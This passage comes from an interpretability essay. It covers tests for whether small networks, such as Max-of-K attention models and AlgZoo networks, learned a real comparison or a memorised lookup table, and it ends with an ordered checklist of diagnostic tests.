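We can infer little about learning from the zero in the first row, because those models receive the numbers only as the results of comparisons, and Mohsenvand proves that such a network must pass whatever its weights. For these models, the test confirmed that the code matches the theorem. The test is a useful diagnostic for the other two rows, where passing was possible but not guaranteed.

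The last row is the most useful because the recoding test exposed a weakness that ordinary accuracy had missed. Depth-first search explores a network of points one branch at a time and, in this task, picks the next point by its position in a numbering, so only the order of positions matters. The trained network was right on every official test graph of 64 points, yet squaring the positions, which keeps their order, changed up to a third of its answers. On graphs of 128 points it was no longer perfect, while a version that only compared positions was still right on every graph.

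A network that always picks the first item would also pass this test. Each recoding therefore needs to be paired with a change that does reorder the items, such as [3, 7, 2, 5] to [3, 7, 2, 9], to check that the answer moves.

The recoding test can also miss a learned comparison. On a list of one 21 and four 20s, the average Max-of-K step is too small and the 20s win. If the 20s become 19s, the order is unchanged, but the 21 now gets about three quarters of the attention and wins. The answer changes even though the head ranks the two numbers correctly both times. Failures that occur only near ties suggest an imprecise comparison, while failures on widely spaced numbers suggest that the network isn't comparing at all. A network that returns the largest value should return the recoded maximum, which may differ from the original.

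### Is a score followed by softmax a learned comparison?

The Max-of-K models pass some of these tests and fail others, so whether they learned a comparison depends on how the term is defined. On one view, they learned only the score, and the comparison is built into the architecture. On the other, a learned score that rises with value and feeds a softmax is a learned comparison.

The best argument for the first view is that softmax makes items compete before any training, as the derivative above shows. The trained weights don't relate one item in the list to another, so the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues can cover every list of four numbers by checking only lists with at most three different numbers. The distinction also has practical effects, since Mohsenvand's softmax networks fail on near-ties and his counting layer, which compares priorities directly, doesn't.

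Defenders of the second view can reply that every neural comparison relies on a fixed function that nobody trained, such as the ReLU in ReLU(b − a). Few people would say that the ten-weight AlgoZoo network failed to learn a comparison just because a designer chose its ReLUs. Everything that makes the attention head's choice correct comes from training. An untrained head ranks the 64 numbers at random. Training puts them in order and makes the steps between them large enough for a list of four, since the average step is 1.236 and the required step is 1.10.

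The ReLU analogy is imperfect. In the AlgZoo network, training had to find the opposite signs that turn a sum into a difference. With random weights, a ReLU unit might compute 0.3a + 0.8b, which does not compare a with b. Softmax compares whatever scores it receives, so training has less left to learn in the attention head, even if the result is equally correct.

The two views also differ on what such a head could do in other tasks. A head that gives each item its own score can only learn rankings in which the order of two items doesn't depend on the rest of the list, which is enough for finding a maximum. In the card game SET, whether a card helps to complete a set depends on the other cards, and no score for single cards ranks the pairs correctly on every table. The second view describes the Max-of-K models well if the question is whether a network can select the largest number. The first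 view is more informative about whether a network has learned to weigh options against each other, because the models learned an order and the comparison was built in.

### A memorised choice that looks like a comparison

A network can be right on every input without representing a score for the options it rejects. For example, a network trained to pick the larger of two digits on all 100 possible pairs could store 100 answers. Raising the smaller digit past the larger one produces another stored pair, so the answer changes correctly. An order-preserving recoding within the digits 0 to 9 also produces a stored pair. When training covers every input, no test of the answers alone can distinguish such a table from a comparison.

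Sharp attention and successful whole-vector patches don't show that a network learned to compare, because a lookup table can produce both. To tell the two apart, one can hold the larger digit at 7, vary the smaller one from 0 to 6, and examine the network's internal activity. If the network compares the digits, some internal quantity should change steadily as the gap narrows, whereas a pure table can produce an unrelated pattern for each pair.

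The simplest way to distinguish a learned comparison from a memorised table is to keep some inputs out of training and test the model on them. Gross and colleagues held out inputs when training their transformers, but the tiny models that learned the names task were trained on all 60 possible inputs. Partial tables are harder to recognise, and the greater-than MLPs in GPT-2 small may implement one.

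### A comparison spread over many neurons

A network can compare numbers even if no single part of it does. In the AlgZoo network with 432 weights, almost every ablation lowered accuracy, so ablation couldn't single out a part that ranks the two largest numbers. In Keane's informal account, the order of those two numbers appears only as a small shift in a rotating pattern across many neurons.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A single neuron in layer 14 of Qwen compares numbers only within a limited range, so someone who tested it on numbers outside that range would see no response and might conclude that it doesn't compare numbers.

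Researchers can search for the score in combinations of neurons, but this makes false positives more likely. They often support a claim about a network's algorithm by matching each variable in the algorithm to something in the activations and checking that interventions on both have the same effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2025 result that this method proves nothing when any form of matching is allowed. A flexible enough search can therefore find a score in a network that has none.

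Researchers can reduce the risk by limiting the search to single directions or small planes, and by running the same search on an untrained network of the same size. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is little evidence that the comparison was learned. Another option is to use the Alignment Research Center's standard, under which an explanation must give a good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights. This doesn't require anyone to locate a score in one place.

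### An order for the tests

Cheap tests should come first, and the flexible searches last, when there is already a reason to expect a comparison.

1. Count the possible inputs and compare them with the number of weights. If a full table could fit, retrain with some inputs held back.
2. Test the answers on new lists, including near-ties and lists longer than those in training. Apply the recoding test, and then raise one loser past the winner. A network that fails on widely spaced numbers probably doesn't compare them, and the remaining tests should look for the rule it uses instead.
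3. Use attention maps and the weights to find candidate scores. Plot each candidate against the items' values, and make the same plot for an untrained copy.
4. Raise one rival and record the other item's score before any softmax or normalisation. If only the softmax weight changes, the network scores items separately. In a recurrent network, record every step, to see whether losers fade and whether close pairs take longer.
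5. Raise a loser's score in small steps and check whether the winner changes at the predicted point. If the patch covers only one direction, compare its effect with that of patching the whole vector.
6. Delete the connections between rivals. If both stay active, those connections carried the competition. If nothing changes, look for backup routes before ruling it out.
7. If the answers pass the second test but no score turns up, search for a distributed code, with the restrictions described above.
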